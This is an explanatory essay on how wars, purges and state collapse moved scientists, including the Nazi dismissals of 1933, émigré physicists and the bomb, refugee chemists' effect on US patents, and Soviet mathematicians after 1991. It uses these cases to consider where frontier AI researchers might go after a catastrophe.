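# Scientific migration after wars and state collapse, and where AI researchers would go after a catastrophe

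## How war and state collapse move scientists

Scientific migration is the movement of researchers from one country to another. Most researchers who migrate do so for their careers, going where the jobs, laboratories and good colleagues are. A smaller number move under pressure, when a government dismisses its scientists, loses a war, runs out of money to pay them, or closes a border and leaves them stranded.

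The field of artificial intelligence has not yet been through a catastrophe, meaning a great-power war, nuclear exchange, severe pandemic or state collapse large enough to disrupt a leading AI country. State collapse means that a government has lost the money or authority to pay, protect or control its people, including scientists. China and the United States matter most, since the think tank Carnegie China placed 40.6% of top AI researchers in China in 2025 and 34.2% in the United States, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The best available guide to where AI researchers would go after a catastrophe is what happened to other scientists in earlier disasters, which moved people in quite different ways.

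### Four ways scientists change countries

Dismissal and flight happen when a government or an invading army makes life impossible for some scientists, and they look for a country that will admit them. On 7 April 1933 the new Nazi government issued a civil service law that it used to remove Jewish scholars and political opponents from German universities. Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022 is another example, although its scientists fled shelling and occupation. People in flight choose their own destination, as far as visas, money and acquaintances allow.

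When a victor captures scientists, by contrast, the recruiter chooses who moves. From 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union searched defeated Germany for rocket engineers, chemists and other specialists and took many of them home, some on contracts and some with no real say. A recruiter of this kind looks for the most useful people, and may want someone mainly to keep them from a rival.

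When a state collapses, scientists may leave without being ordered out. After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, most of its institutes stayed open, but their salaries no longer bought much. Scientists had to choose between taking a job abroad, changing occupation at home, and waiting. Foreign governments worried about where the weapons designers would go. That worry lies behind the question in Physics Today's *learning to build the bomb*: where does a would-be nuclear state find its workforce, if it is not hiring unemployed former Soviet scientists?

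Border closures strand people in transit. When governments closed their borders in 2020 because of COVID-19, students due to take up places abroad, researchers between posts and scientists visiting other countries were stuck. Whether they could travel depended on their timing and passport, and hardly at all on their scientific merit.

Real events combine these mechanisms. Ukraine barred most men of military age from leaving in the same weeks that the war was driving other people out, so a war can push some scientists out of a country while border rules keep others in. Separating the mechanisms is still useful because a different party decides in each case: the scientist in flight, the victor after a capture, the foreign employer when pay fails, and the border official when frontiers close. A forecast about AI researchers needs to specify which party is deciding.

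### What a scientist carries

Governments have gone to great trouble to get the people who work in foreign laboratories, even though they could read published results in journals and send spies for unpublished ones. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people learn by practice and from colleagues and that nobody has fully written down. The stock example is riding a bicycle, which most adults can do but hardly any could explain.

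The best-known argument that advanced weapons physics also depends on such knowledge comes from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh. They published it in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1995, and MacKenzie (1996) reprinted it almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*. They disputed the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. Explicit knowledge, which can be put into words, symbols and diagrams, is safe once enough copies exist, but skills decay without practice and are lost if the last people who have them die without training successors. If bomb design rests partly on skill, then after a long enough break (they suggest two generations), later designers would have the drawings but be unable to use them. They would have to reinvent the weapon, which might be no easier than inventing it the first time.

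MacKenzie and Spinardi write that widely copied explicit knowledge survives "barring social catastrophe". That qualification matters more for AI than it did for disarmament, because a nuclear war would be such a catastrophe, and files and data centres may be lost along with the people.

Their evidence starts at Los Alamos, the wartime American bomb laboratory. The basic idea of the weapon was in place by early 1943, and the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the rest would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, had guessed that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The technical staff grew to around 3,000. Much of their work was practical: casting high explosive without cracks or bubbles, learning to mould plutonium, and getting a shell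 of explosive to detonate at every point at almost the same instant.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they did not trust the programs without human judgement. They said that a newcomer who knew the physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put the whole craft into a classified textbook and failed. One insider counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the interviewees had a stake in the matter, because a ban on nuclear testing was in prospect and they could argue against it by saying their judgement was irreplaceable. But laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either.

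The most relevant evidence on migration comes from attempts to copy the American bomb. The Soviet team took four years, working with a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, but with no one who had worked there. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, had to explain why he wanted so many, and eventually needed many times that number. Britain was far better placed, because more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos and helped to write a working manual from memory. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Britain still took five years, from 1947 to 1952, and a research establishment that planners had expected to employ fewer than 400 people had over 5,000 by the start of 1952.

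Those years don't show how much the missing know-how slowed either country, because both also had to build a plutonium industry from nothing, and Britain's project had to compete with other parts of the state for skilled staff. The first tests of the later nuclear powers also seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi concede is evidence against a strong version of their view. The crucible is better evidence than the timing. Skill at Los Alamos was spread over thousands of people in narrow jobs, and twenty well-connected alumni took with them only the parts they had worked on. A country that recruits a few famous scientists from a broken laboratory would probably also get only part of its skill.

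The United States paused nuclear testing for three years from 1958, which provides a small example of what happens when practice stops. Interviewees recalled that confidence in the computer programs rose during the pause, especially once some of the senior people had left. A test after the pause showed that the programs had badly underestimated how much radioactive decay would affect an ageing weapon.

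MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their own claim. Later builders benefit a good deal from knowing that a bomb can be built. The Soviet project went from a modest effort to top priority after Hiroshima proved it possible. Useful skills also survive in related fields, such as nuclear power and the shaping of explosive charges, and someone content with a crude weapon might not need most of the craft. In a newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they acknowledge that South Africa took such shortcuts to some extent. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, later treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside the unravelling of its materials, institutions and the meanings people attach to it.

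### Frontier researchers and compute

Bomb-making is an imperfect guide to AI because far more of an AI laboratory's work already exists as files. These include trained models, which hold abilities that nobody wrote down as instructions but which anyone with access can copy exactly. The copy does not include what the team learned by building the model, such as which experiments failed, which early signs of trouble mattered, and why the team dropped an approach that looks attractive on paper. It is hard to say how valuable that experience is. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, assume that AI workers take tacit knowledge with them when they change firms. They mapped job moves between 2010 and 2022 from a database of about 535 million employment records, and found that a firm one standard deviation more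 central in the network of AI moves had an enterprise value about 2.3% higher the following year, even after they allowed for the size of its AI workforce. This result is consistent with their assumption but does not establish it, because job records do not show what anyone knew, and a firm with good prospects may simply attract people.

*AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of more than 460 million job records, notes that little is known about whether AI knowledge spreads through job moves. Its results suggest that people from firms with few layers of management and lean staffing bring more AI knowledge to their next job, apparently because they had worked as generalists. If so, two researchers with the same publications could contribute quite different amounts to a country that took them in.

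Few people are frontier researchers, meaning people with direct experience of building the most capable AI models. Most people who publish on AI have never worked on the largest systems. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the people who founded, staffed and led the leading organisations as a small, dense network. It traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had itself drawn heavily on Google Brain. A government deciding which frontier researchers to rescue or seize would therefore have few people to choose from.

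It would also need compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. In *America and China*, a November 2026 Hoover Institution essay, Dan Wang says the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. He lists access to compute, higher pay and talented colleagues among the things that draw Chinese researchers to America. A catastrophe could destroy compute and spare researchers, or the reverse, so it is unclear which would be scarcer afterwards.

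Ordinary friction at borders is already changing who moves. Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, told the broadcaster CNA in June 2026 that elite researchers may still have the means to cross between the American and Chinese systems, but that students and mid-career engineers find it harder. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li as saying, "What stops moving is the tacit layer."

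### Measuring what scientists contribute

It is hard to measure what a country gains when a good scientist arrives, or loses when one leaves, because good scientists tend to work in good laboratories. In a study of doctoral students, the economist Fabian Waldinger points out that a better laboratory raises professors' output and also helps their students (Waldinger, 2010). A simple comparison of universities with and without eminent professors therefore credits the professors with the effects of the equipment. University quality is also hard to measure, which adds further error. Removing professors at random would solve the problem, but no one will run that experiment.

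Researchers can instead use a natural experiment, an event outside their control that affects some people and not others, and estimate its effect by comparing the two groups. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) gives a sudden migration as its example. In April 1980 Fidel Castro unexpectedly allowed Cubans to leave. Between May and September, 125,000 of them went to the United States, and Miami's labour force grew by around 7%. David Card compared wages and employment in Miami with those in four other cities, which he used to estimate what would have happened in Miami without the newcomers, and found no harm to residents with little education. The comparison works because the migration was sudden. Migrants normally head for places that are already growing, so nobody can tell whether they caused the growth or followed it.

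The dismissals of 1933 are useful for the same reason. The Nazi government chose its victims by ancestry and politics rather than research quality, and some university departments were hit much harder than others. Waldinger used the loss of mathematics professors to study the effects on doctoral students. Later, in *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he studied whether physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts in Germany became less productive after losing good colleagues. His paper *Bombs, Brains, and Science* adds a second shock, the Allied bombing of university buildings, to compare the effects of losing researchers with those of losing the buildings they worked in.

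A state's collapse provides less clear evidence. Inside the country, salaries, equipment and colleagues disappear together, so it is hard to say which loss did the damage. The effects are easier to measure abroad, because mathematicians in a receiving country did nothing to cause the collapse that sent them new competitors and collaborators. Capture provides the least useful evidence, because a victor's recruiters choose people for their ability, so comparing those taken with those left behind partly measures how well the recruiters judged talent.

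Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, who shared the 2021 economics prize with Card, showed that even a clean natural experiment reveals an effect only for the people whose behaviour it changed. Estimates based on scientists who emigrated and found posts abroad may therefore not apply to colleagues who never got a visa. Applying the estimates to AI is harder still, because a mathematician who fled in 1933 could resume work with a desk, a library and someone to talk to, while a frontier AI researcher cannot do the same job in a country without a large stock of chips.

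## Scholars who fled Nazi Germany: who got out and where they went

### The dismissals

The civil service law of 7 April 1933 applied to universities because German professors were state officials. Paragraph 3 forced officials "of non-Aryan descent" to retire, and paragraph 4 let ministers dismiss anyone whose political past cast doubt on their loyalty (German History in Documents and Images, *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service (April 7, 1933)*). Nobody could appeal. Four days later, a regulation defined a non-Aryan as anyone with even one Jewish grandparent, so the law also covered baptised Christians with Jewish ancestry (Jewish Virtual Library, *Regulation Concerning the Requirement that Civil Servants Be Aryans*).

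The law exempted three groups: officials in post since 1 August 1914, men who had fought at the front in the First World War, and anyone who had lost a father or son in it. The ministry read the second exemption narrowly. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported an official ruling that a front-line fighter must have taken part in a battle, which excluded nurses in front-line hospitals. Most exempted academics kept their posts until the Nuremberg Laws of September 1935, whose regulations forced out the remaining Jewish officials by the end of that year. In 1937 the government concluded that officials with Jewish spouses, whom it had already forbidden to fly the national flag, should retire.

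*Die Vertreibung von Wissenschaftlern aus den deutschen Universitäten 1933–1945* (Grüttner and Kinas, 2007) gives the best count of the losses. It documents 901 dismissals at 15 of Germany's 23 universities and, by scaling up an earlier survey, estimates 1,145 for all 23, or 18.6% of the teaching staff of winter 1932/33. About 72% of the 901 were Jewish or of partly Jewish descent, and another 9% had a Jewish spouse. The rest were mostly social democrats, liberals, churchmen and outspoken conservatives. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum gives a larger total of 2,000 to 3,000 scholars by 1938, but it includes Austria. Grüttner and Kinas also leave out technical universities, research institutes and junior assistants, so they do not count Edward Teller, then an assistant at Göttingen and later a designer of the hydrogen bomb.

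Frankfurt lost 36.5% of its teachers and Berlin 34.9%, while Tübingen lost 4%. Tübingen had few to dismiss because it had hardly appointed any Jews before 1933, and local zeal had little to do with the difference. Losses also varied by discipline. In a talk that the Minnesota Daily reported, the historian Ute Deichmann said that 25% of chemists and 13% of biologists emigrated or lost their posts.

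Colleagues who kept their jobs rarely protested. In 1931 German universities had about three qualified junior academics for every two full professorships, and the purge created vacancies. When the chemist Otto Hahn proposed a joint protest by eminent professors, the physicist Max Planck replied that if 30 of them protested, 150 others would declare their support for Hitler the next day because they wanted the posts.

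Austria went through the same process in months. After Germany annexed the country in March 1938, the University of Vienna removed around 350 teachers, more than 200 on racial grounds and 130 on political ones, according to the university's *Expulsion of teachers and students in 1938*. Grüttner and Kinas cite a loss of 45% of its teaching staff, a much higher share than at any university in Germany.

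### Getting out and getting in

*Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024) notes that Germany placed no formal restriction on emigration in the 1930s, though it used a "flight tax" to seize the assets of Jews who left. Until the war, scholars had more trouble finding a country that would take them than leaving Germany. Germany did not forbid Jews to leave until October 1941.

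The US Immigration Act of 1924 set an annual quota for each country of birth. Germany's was nearly 26,000, and for most of the 1930s American consuls did not fill it. They could refuse anyone they thought "likely to become a public charge", which during the Depression could mean almost anyone without savings or a job. Professors could enter outside the quota, with a spouse and young children, if they had taught for the previous two years and were coming to teach. This favoured people who moved quickly, because a lecturer whom German law had forced out in 1933 might no longer meet the two-year test by 1936. A consul could also decide that a researcher at an institute without students had never been a professor.

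Britain had no national quotas, but an immigration officer could turn away a foreigner who had neither means nor a work permit. In both countries, then, a visa depended largely on having a job, and jobs were scarce. American universities were cutting staff, and many departments did not want Jewish colleagues. Edward R. Murrow, later a broadcaster, was then assistant director of the main American rescue committee. In a letter reproduced in Wilson College's *Edward R. Murrow*, he complained of "the general indifference of the university world" and attributed part of it to latent antisemitism.

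### Whom the rescuers chose

The main committees formed in the spring and summer of 1933 and kept in touch through a shared liaison, the Austrian political scientist Walter Kotschnig (Botstiber Institute for Austrian-American Studies, *Walter Kotschnig and the German Refugee Scholar Crisis*). In Britain, William Beveridge, director of the London School of Economics, set up the Academic Assistance Council, with the physicist Ernest Rutherford as president. It paid scholars small maintenance grants, funded partly from British academics' salaries, if referees vouched for their research. The grants were meant to be temporary, and many recipients later moved to the United States.

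The American counterpart, the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars in New York, generally made its grants to universities that wanted to employ a particular refugee, so scholars whom no university requested had little chance. It also preferred established scholars, partly to avoid setting refugees against young Americans looking for their first post. The New York Public Library, which holds the committee's records, says that some 6,000 scholars and professionals appealed to it and that it assisted 335, about one in eighteen. Its files include recommendations from colleagues, as well as American officials' assessments of each applicant's teaching and personality, which prejudice could easily influence.

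The Rockefeller Foundation typically paid half of a refugee scholar's salary. In June 1940, with France falling, its director for social sciences, Joseph Willits, proposed to "shop for the best" and to do it "cold-bloodedly". A vice-president, Thomas Appleget, warned that a "hardboiled desire to save intellect" would get mixed up with the wish to rescue people in danger. The foundation went ahead anyway, requiring candidates to be outstanding, in their productive years, in some danger, likely to improve American scholarship, and sure of at least two years' teaching. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation's programmes aided 303 scholars between 1933 and 1945, including six Nobel laureates and six who later won the prize.

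The emergency programme that began in 1940 made 89 of those awards, but only 52 of the recipients reached America to teach. By then exit controls, which barred people from leaving a country or required them to get permission, had become as serious an obstacle as entry visas. The physiologist Otto Meyerhof had a Nobel Prize, a post at the University of Pennsylvania and American visas, but the armistice between France and Germany barred German émigrés from leaving France, so he and his wife crossed the Pyrenees on foot. The historian Marc Bloch also had an American offer, but French law kept his two eldest sons in the country and he would not go without them. He joined the Resistance, and the Gestapo shot him in June 1944.

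Scholars who were refused help are harder to trace than those who were rescued. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2021), in an earlier working paper, describe the case of the mathematician Felix Hausdorff, a founder of topology. He asked Richard Courant, a former Göttingen professor by then in New York, to find him a research fellowship, but Courant could not. Hausdorff killed himself in 1942, in his seventies, when he was facing deportation. He was far more eminent than many who got out, but he was too old for a committee that wanted scholars with productive years ahead of them.

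Turkey recruited refugee scholars directly. In the summer of 1933, the government of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk closed the old university in Istanbul, dismissed most of its professors and opened a new one. Philipp Schwartz, a pathologist dismissed from Frankfurt, had founded a self-help association of refugee scholars in Zurich. He went to Ankara that July and agreed on about thirty appointments in a single meeting. The contracts required the newcomers to learn Turkish and write textbooks. Turkey needed a whole faculty at once, so it hired scholars in groups, while Britain and America were considering them individually. Becker and colleagues find that 51 of the German Jewish academics in their data worked at Istanbul at some point between 1934 and 1945, more than at any other foreign university except Cambridge. But they count only 36 in all of Turkey at the start of 1945, which suggests that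 Turkey had more trouble keeping these scholars than recruiting them.

### How much it helped to know someone abroad

Courant wrote letters for at least eight other mathematicians and found posts for several. Stories like his cannot show how much such contacts mattered, because the well connected were often also the most able. To measure the effect of contacts, Becker and colleagues, four economists including Waldinger, identified 1,370 dismissed academics with at least one Jewish grandparent. They used contemporary lists, studies of single universities and subjects, shipping records, naturalisation papers and obituaries, and could establish where 1,327 of the academics were at the key dates.

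By January 1939, 74% of the academics had emigrated, compared with 31% of German Jews as a whole. By January 1945, the rates were 81% and 51%. About 6% of the academics were killed by the Nazis or died as a direct result of persecution. Grüttner and Kinas give a lower emigration rate of 62%, but their 901 academics include people dismissed for their politics or their marriages, who were often in less danger. By 1945, the United States had 473 of the academics and Britain had 246, together about two-thirds of those who got out. Palestine was third, with 67.

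Becker and colleagues counted how many "early émigrés" each academic knew, meaning Jewish colleagues who had worked in the same subject and city between 1929 and 1933 and had left Germany by January 1935. The average academic knew about 11. They then compared people with the same history of cities and subjects, whose ties differed only because colleagues had come and gone at different times. They did this because a sought-after physicist who had worked in several departments would have both more contacts and more offers. For example, the mathematician Stefan Cohn-Vossen left Göttingen for Cologne in 1930 and later emigrated early. Mathematicians who reached Göttingen before he left had one more tie to an early émigré than those who came after.

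Early émigrés might still have had something in common with the colleagues who later followed them. To address this, Becker and colleagues used only the part of each academic's contacts abroad that was predicted by the early dismissal of that academic's colleagues, a method economists call an instrumental variable. Because of the exemptions of 1933, whether those colleagues lost their posts in 1933 or in 1935 depended largely on matters such as whether they had seen combat in the First World War. Dismissal pushed people abroad, so each colleague dismissed early gave an academic roughly 0.6 more contacts abroad.

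The method works only if colleagues' dismissals affected a person's emigration through those contacts alone. The dismissals might also have served as a warning, but the law was national news, so every Jewish academic had already been warned. The study also randomly reassigned academics to subjects 1,000 times while keeping their actual moves between cities. None of these false networks produced an effect as large as the real one.

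Ten more ties to early émigrés made an academic 5 percentage points more likely to have emigrated by 1939. Having worked abroad before 1933 helped about as much. Academics in the top tenth by reputation had a larger advantage, 11.5 points over the bottom half. The effect of ties came entirely from academics still in Germany at the start of 1935. Fewer than half of them got out by 1939, and ten more ties raised their chance of doing so by nearly 14 points. That estimate is less reliable because those who stayed until 1935 had partly chosen to.

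| Ten more early émigrés among an academic's... | Change in chance of emigrating by 1939 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| professional colleagues, all | 5.0 |
| colleagues until 1933 | 9.7 |
| colleagues who had parted by 1933 | 5.0 |
| colleagues, in natural sciences and medicine | 3.5 |
| colleagues, in humanities and social sciences | 14.8 |
| family | about 4 |
| wider Jewish community in the city | none |

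Family ties look nearly as strong as professional ones in the table, but the average academic had fewer than one early émigré in the family, so colleagues made much more difference overall. Becker and colleagues could identify relatives only roughly, by matching surnames and cities. The lack of a community effect is more surprising, since other economists using the same residence records found a sizeable one for German Jews in general. A likely reason is that a neighbour in New York could help someone find a room or a sponsor, but not a professorship in physics.

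The difference between disciplines suggests that colleagues who had already emigrated helped by telling people abroad how good an academic was. Foreign physicists could judge a German physicist by reading his papers, but a historian's work was harder to assess from abroad, so a former colleague's word counted for more. Ties also helped less when the academic's reputation later declined, perhaps because the early émigrés knew things that a list of publications did not show. If this carries over to AI, former colleagues abroad would matter most to frontier researchers, whose best work is often secret, and less to academics with a public record.

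Ties to early émigrés affected where academics went even more than whether they left. Ten more ties to émigrés in Britain or America raised an academic's chance of going to one of those two countries by 43 percentage points and cut the chance of going anywhere else by 30. Ten more ties to émigrés in other countries had roughly the opposite effect, and the net effect on leaving was close to zero. These estimates are less certain than the main result because the timing of dismissals predicts who left early but not where they went. Even so, former colleagues from Germany had a 5% chance of working in the same subject and foreign city at some point between 1934 and 1945, compared with 0.3% for academics who had not been colleagues. A country that took in a few academics in 1933 therefore also influenced where their colleagues went later.

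### Refugee physicists and the atomic bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left Berlin in the spring of 1933 and helped Beveridge start the Academic Assistance Council. That autumn, in London, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but nobody yet knew of an element that would sustain one. In December 1938 Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, still working in Berlin, found that uranium struck by neutrons produced barium. Their former collaborator Lise Meitner had fled to Sweden after Germany annexed Austria and her Austrian passport no longer protected her. She and her nephew, Otto Robert Frisch, worked out that the uranium nucleus had split.

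By then Szilard was in New York, and he feared that Germany would build a bomb. In the summer of 1939 he and two other Hungarian émigrés, Eugene Wigner and Teller, enlisted Albert Einstein, who signed a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August. Grüttner and Kinas credit these four with setting the American bomb project in motion. The letter led the government to appoint a committee, but the committee's first grant was $6,000 and progress was slow for the next two years.

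A calculation by Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham had more effect. Frisch was visiting the university when war broke out, and stayed. Peierls, a Berlin-born theorist, was already a professor there. The physics department's urgent work was on radar, but security rules kept enemy aliens away from it. Frisch was an enemy alien, and Peierls became a British subject only in early 1940. Fission research was unrestricted because most physicists expected a bomb to need tonnes of uranium, too heavy for any aircraft. The two men were therefore free to work out how much a bomb would need if the uranium were nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily. Their memorandum of March 1940 estimated about a kilogram. The real figure is in the tens of kilograms, but an aircraft could carry that too. The British committee that followed up the memorandum reported in July 1941 that a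 bomb was feasible, which did much to persuade the United States to begin serious work on one.

At Los Alamos the émigrés were a small part of the staff but held some of the most important positions. Hans Bethe ran the theoretical division. Enrico Fermi, who had left Italy after its racial laws of 1938, led another division. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors fissioned spontaneously too often for the simplest bomb design, so the laboratory had to turn to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the metal. John von Neumann helped design the explosive charges, and Peierls led the theoretical work on implosion. One of Peierls's recruits was the spy Klaus Fuchs, also a refugee from Germany.

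Becker and colleagues use Bethe as their example of an academic whose reputation before 1933 was in the lower half of his field but later rose far above that. A committee that chose only scholars who were already eminent could easily have passed him over.

### Did the expulsions cost Germany the bomb?

In 1978 the journalist Sebastian Haffner argued that without Hitler's antisemitism, Germany rather than America would probably have built the first bomb. Some senior Nazis came to regret the losses. Hermann Göring said in 1942 that it was wrong to dismiss important researchers only because they had a Jewish background or a Jewish wife, and in 1943 the rector of Freiburg told other rectors that the émigrés had strengthened the enemy. Neither man knew about the Manhattan Project, but falling behind in radar had alarmed the leadership.

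Most historians of the German project explain its failure in other ways. Mark Walker stresses the army's decision in the winter of 1941–42 to give up control of the research because it concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The army decided this even though Germany had started early and still had Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and a capable group of nuclear scientists. The American project went on to cost about $2 billion and employ more than 100,000 people at its peak. Germany was fighting on several fronts and would soon be under heavy bombing, so it could hardly have matched that effort even with every expelled physicist still there.

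Other historians blame scientific error. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Allied mission that investigated the project, thought the Germans had never properly understood how a bomb would work, and Paul Lawrence Rose later made a similar case against Heisenberg. When British intelligence secretly recorded the captured scientists in August 1945, Heisenberg's first estimates of the uranium needed were much too high. Robert Jungk and later Thomas Powers proposed that Heisenberg and others held back on moral grounds, but the recordings offer little support for this, and few historians now accept it.

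If scientific errors held back the German nuclear project, the expulsions are part of the reason, because a country that drives out many of its best theorists has fewer people to catch a leading physicist's mistakes. The closest thing to a direct comparison is between American and German work on graphite, which can slow neutrons in a reactor but fails if it contains traces of boron. In New York, Szilard pressed manufacturers for purer graphite. In Germany, a 1941 measurement on impure graphite helped turn the project towards heavy water, which was scarce and came from a Norwegian plant that saboteurs attacked in 1943. Even here, the missing scientists are only part of the explanation, because Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist who had stayed in Germany, identified the boron problem and the army still preferred heavy water, partly because of cost.

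It is easier to show that the expulsions helped the Allies than that they stopped Germany. Frisch and Peierls got Britain interested in a bomb sooner, and Britain's interest in turn hastened America's. Someone else would probably have done their calculation eventually, since James Chadwick, the British discoverer of the neutron, was already investigating the question at Liverpool. The refugees may therefore have sped up the bomb by months rather than made it possible. Those months still mattered, because the first test took place in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered and a month before Japan did. With a modest delay, the war might have ended before anyone had a bomb to use.

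## Measured gains to host countries and losses at home

Nobody has a good estimate of what the refugee physicists were worth to the United States, because much of their work was secret and they rarely patented it. Refugee chemists are easier to assess because chemical inventors rely on patents more than most. They can define a new compound or process precisely, and rivals can often work out a secret recipe by analysis. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, found that after 1933 American inventors took out 31% more patents in the fields where the émigré chemists worked, excluding the émigrés' own patents.

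### Émigré chemists and American patents

Faculty directories from the early 1930s list 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, 26 of whom went on to work in the United States. Moser and colleagues searched for every American patent that any of the 535 received between 1920 and 1970, and sorted the patents into 166 US Patent Office classes. At least one émigré to America held a patent in 60 of these classes, while the patents in the other 106 all belonged to other chemists on the list. Those 106 classes are the comparison group because German chemists led the world before the war, and a field that attracted them might have grown in America even without refugees.

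Before 1933, American inventors received an average of 149 patents a year in each émigré class and 218 in each comparison class. From 1933 to 1970 the averages were 287 and 249, so the émigré classes gained about 108 patents a year more than the others. After adjusting for foreign patenting in the class, its age, and agreements among firms to pool their patents, Moser and colleagues attribute a gain of about 75 patents a year to the émigrés, or 31% of the comparison classes' average. The gap opened only after 1933 and was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s. It was also wider where the émigrés had been more active. Classes with three or more émigré patents gained about 130 patents a year, while classes with just one gained about 17, which could be due to chance.

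The gain could reflect émigrés moving into promising fields once they were in America. Moser and colleagues address this with an instrument, as Becker and colleagues did for contacts abroad. They use the patent classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, whether or not those chemists ever reached America. The chemists had not chosen their fields by guessing which would flourish in the United States a decade later. Their earlier fields therefore help to predict where émigrés would work, but should have no other connection with American success. With this method, the estimated gain is 71%.

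The more careful method probably gives the larger number because the United States did not get first choice of the refugees or place them where they could contribute most. Oxford and Cambridge were keen to hire the most prominent, and antisemitism kept others out of good American positions. The chemical company Du Pont turned away Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. If refugees ended up in fields where American invention was weak, a simple comparison would understate their contribution. But the 71% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 23% to 118%, so the lower figure from the simple comparison is safer to quote.

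The patent records show no sign that American chemists became more inventive by learning from their new colleagues. Among 210,410 American inventors who had already patented before 1933, those who worked mainly in the émigrés' fields did no better afterwards than the rest, and perhaps slightly worse. The rise came from newcomers, with about 58 more inventors a year entering each émigré class than expected from the comparison classes, an increase of 35%. Three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes.

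Some of these newcomers worked directly with the émigrés. Moser and colleagues identify 47 people who shared a patent with one. These 47 had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards. Most of the later patents did not name an émigré, and 83% were solely in émigré fields. Part of the increase arises because only people with a patent could be included in the group, but this does not explain their choice of field. The collaborators' own collaborators, another 154 people, moved in the same direction. Training people takes time, which would explain why the gain was largest some twenty years after the dismissals.

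The 31% estimate is better read as the effect of refugee chemists in general than of the professors alone, with the professors' patent classes indicating the fields in which the refugees worked. Seventy-five extra patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, though some patents may count in more than one class. That total is hard to credit entirely to 26 professors, only 13 of whom ever held an American patent. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were the visible part of a larger movement. They traced 34 younger German chemists who also moved to America but had never held a faculty post, and found that two-thirds of these chemists' later patents were solely in the professors' classes.

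The émigrés' fields might also have caught up anyway, since American inventors had been less active in them before 1933. The instrument does not rule this out, because the dismissed chemists' old fields had also started low. When Moser and colleagues let each class continue along its own pre-1933 trend, the estimate stays about the same size but becomes much less certain, and it shrinks in the version that uses the dismissed chemists' old fields directly.

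The method also compares fields with one another, so it can count a shift of inventors between fields as a gain. Moser and colleagues treat first-time inventors as a net gain to American invention, because they were not switching from other kinds of chemistry. But émigrés can also attract young chemists who would otherwise have started in another field. The number of first-time inventors rose from 92 to 112 a year in each émigré class, while it fell from 144 to 109 in each comparison class. Part of the fall is an artefact, because the records begin in 1920 and an inventor whose earlier patents date from 1915 looks like a beginner in the 1920s. Even so, some of the émigré fields' gain may have been other fields' loss, and the rise in American invention as a whole was probably less than 31%.

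### Soviet mathematicians in the American job market

The mathematicians who left the former Soviet Union in the 1990s brought at least as much talent, but Americans working on the same problems did worse after the émigrés arrived. Borjas and Doran could measure this in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) because the two countries' mathematicians had worked separately for decades. Soviet officials opened letters to and from foreign colleagues, and Soviet mathematicians needed permission to publish abroad. The two groups came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. When the barriers fell, some Americans faced formidable new competitors in their own speciality, while others were barely affected.

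Borjas and Doran find that 1,051 of the 12,224 mathematicians active in the Soviet Union before its collapse emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. From 1978 to 1991, those 336 published an average of 17.8 papers each, compared with 8.1 for Soviet mathematicians who never left and 6.7 for American mathematicians.

Borjas and Doran scored each of 29,392 American mathematicians by how closely the fields of their earlier papers matched the Soviet pattern, from no relation (0) to a perfect match (1). Their comparison of high and low scorers after 1992 implies that a mathematician with a perfect match would have published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than one with a score of 0, or 2.2 fewer by 2008. The average American published 6.8 papers in that period. Nobody matched perfectly; the highest score among the ten most prolific Americans was about 0.63, and the average American thesis adviser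 scored 0.09. The typical loss was therefore far smaller, and a minority of mathematicians bore most of the total.

The quarter of American mathematicians whose work most resembled Soviet mathematics wrote about a fifth fewer papers that reached the top tenth by citations. Those who wrote papers with an émigré saw neither this decline nor a gain. Younger mathematicians suffered most. Those who had first published after 1980 were about 10 percentage points more likely to end up at another institution, usually one that produced much less research, if their department later hired a Soviet émigré. Older colleagues in the same departments were no more likely to move. Some of those who left the field went to Wall Street.

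Borjas and Doran tested whether American mathematics as a whole had grown. They used the way output changed with age before 1992 to project what each American mathematician would have published, then compared the projection with the actual record.

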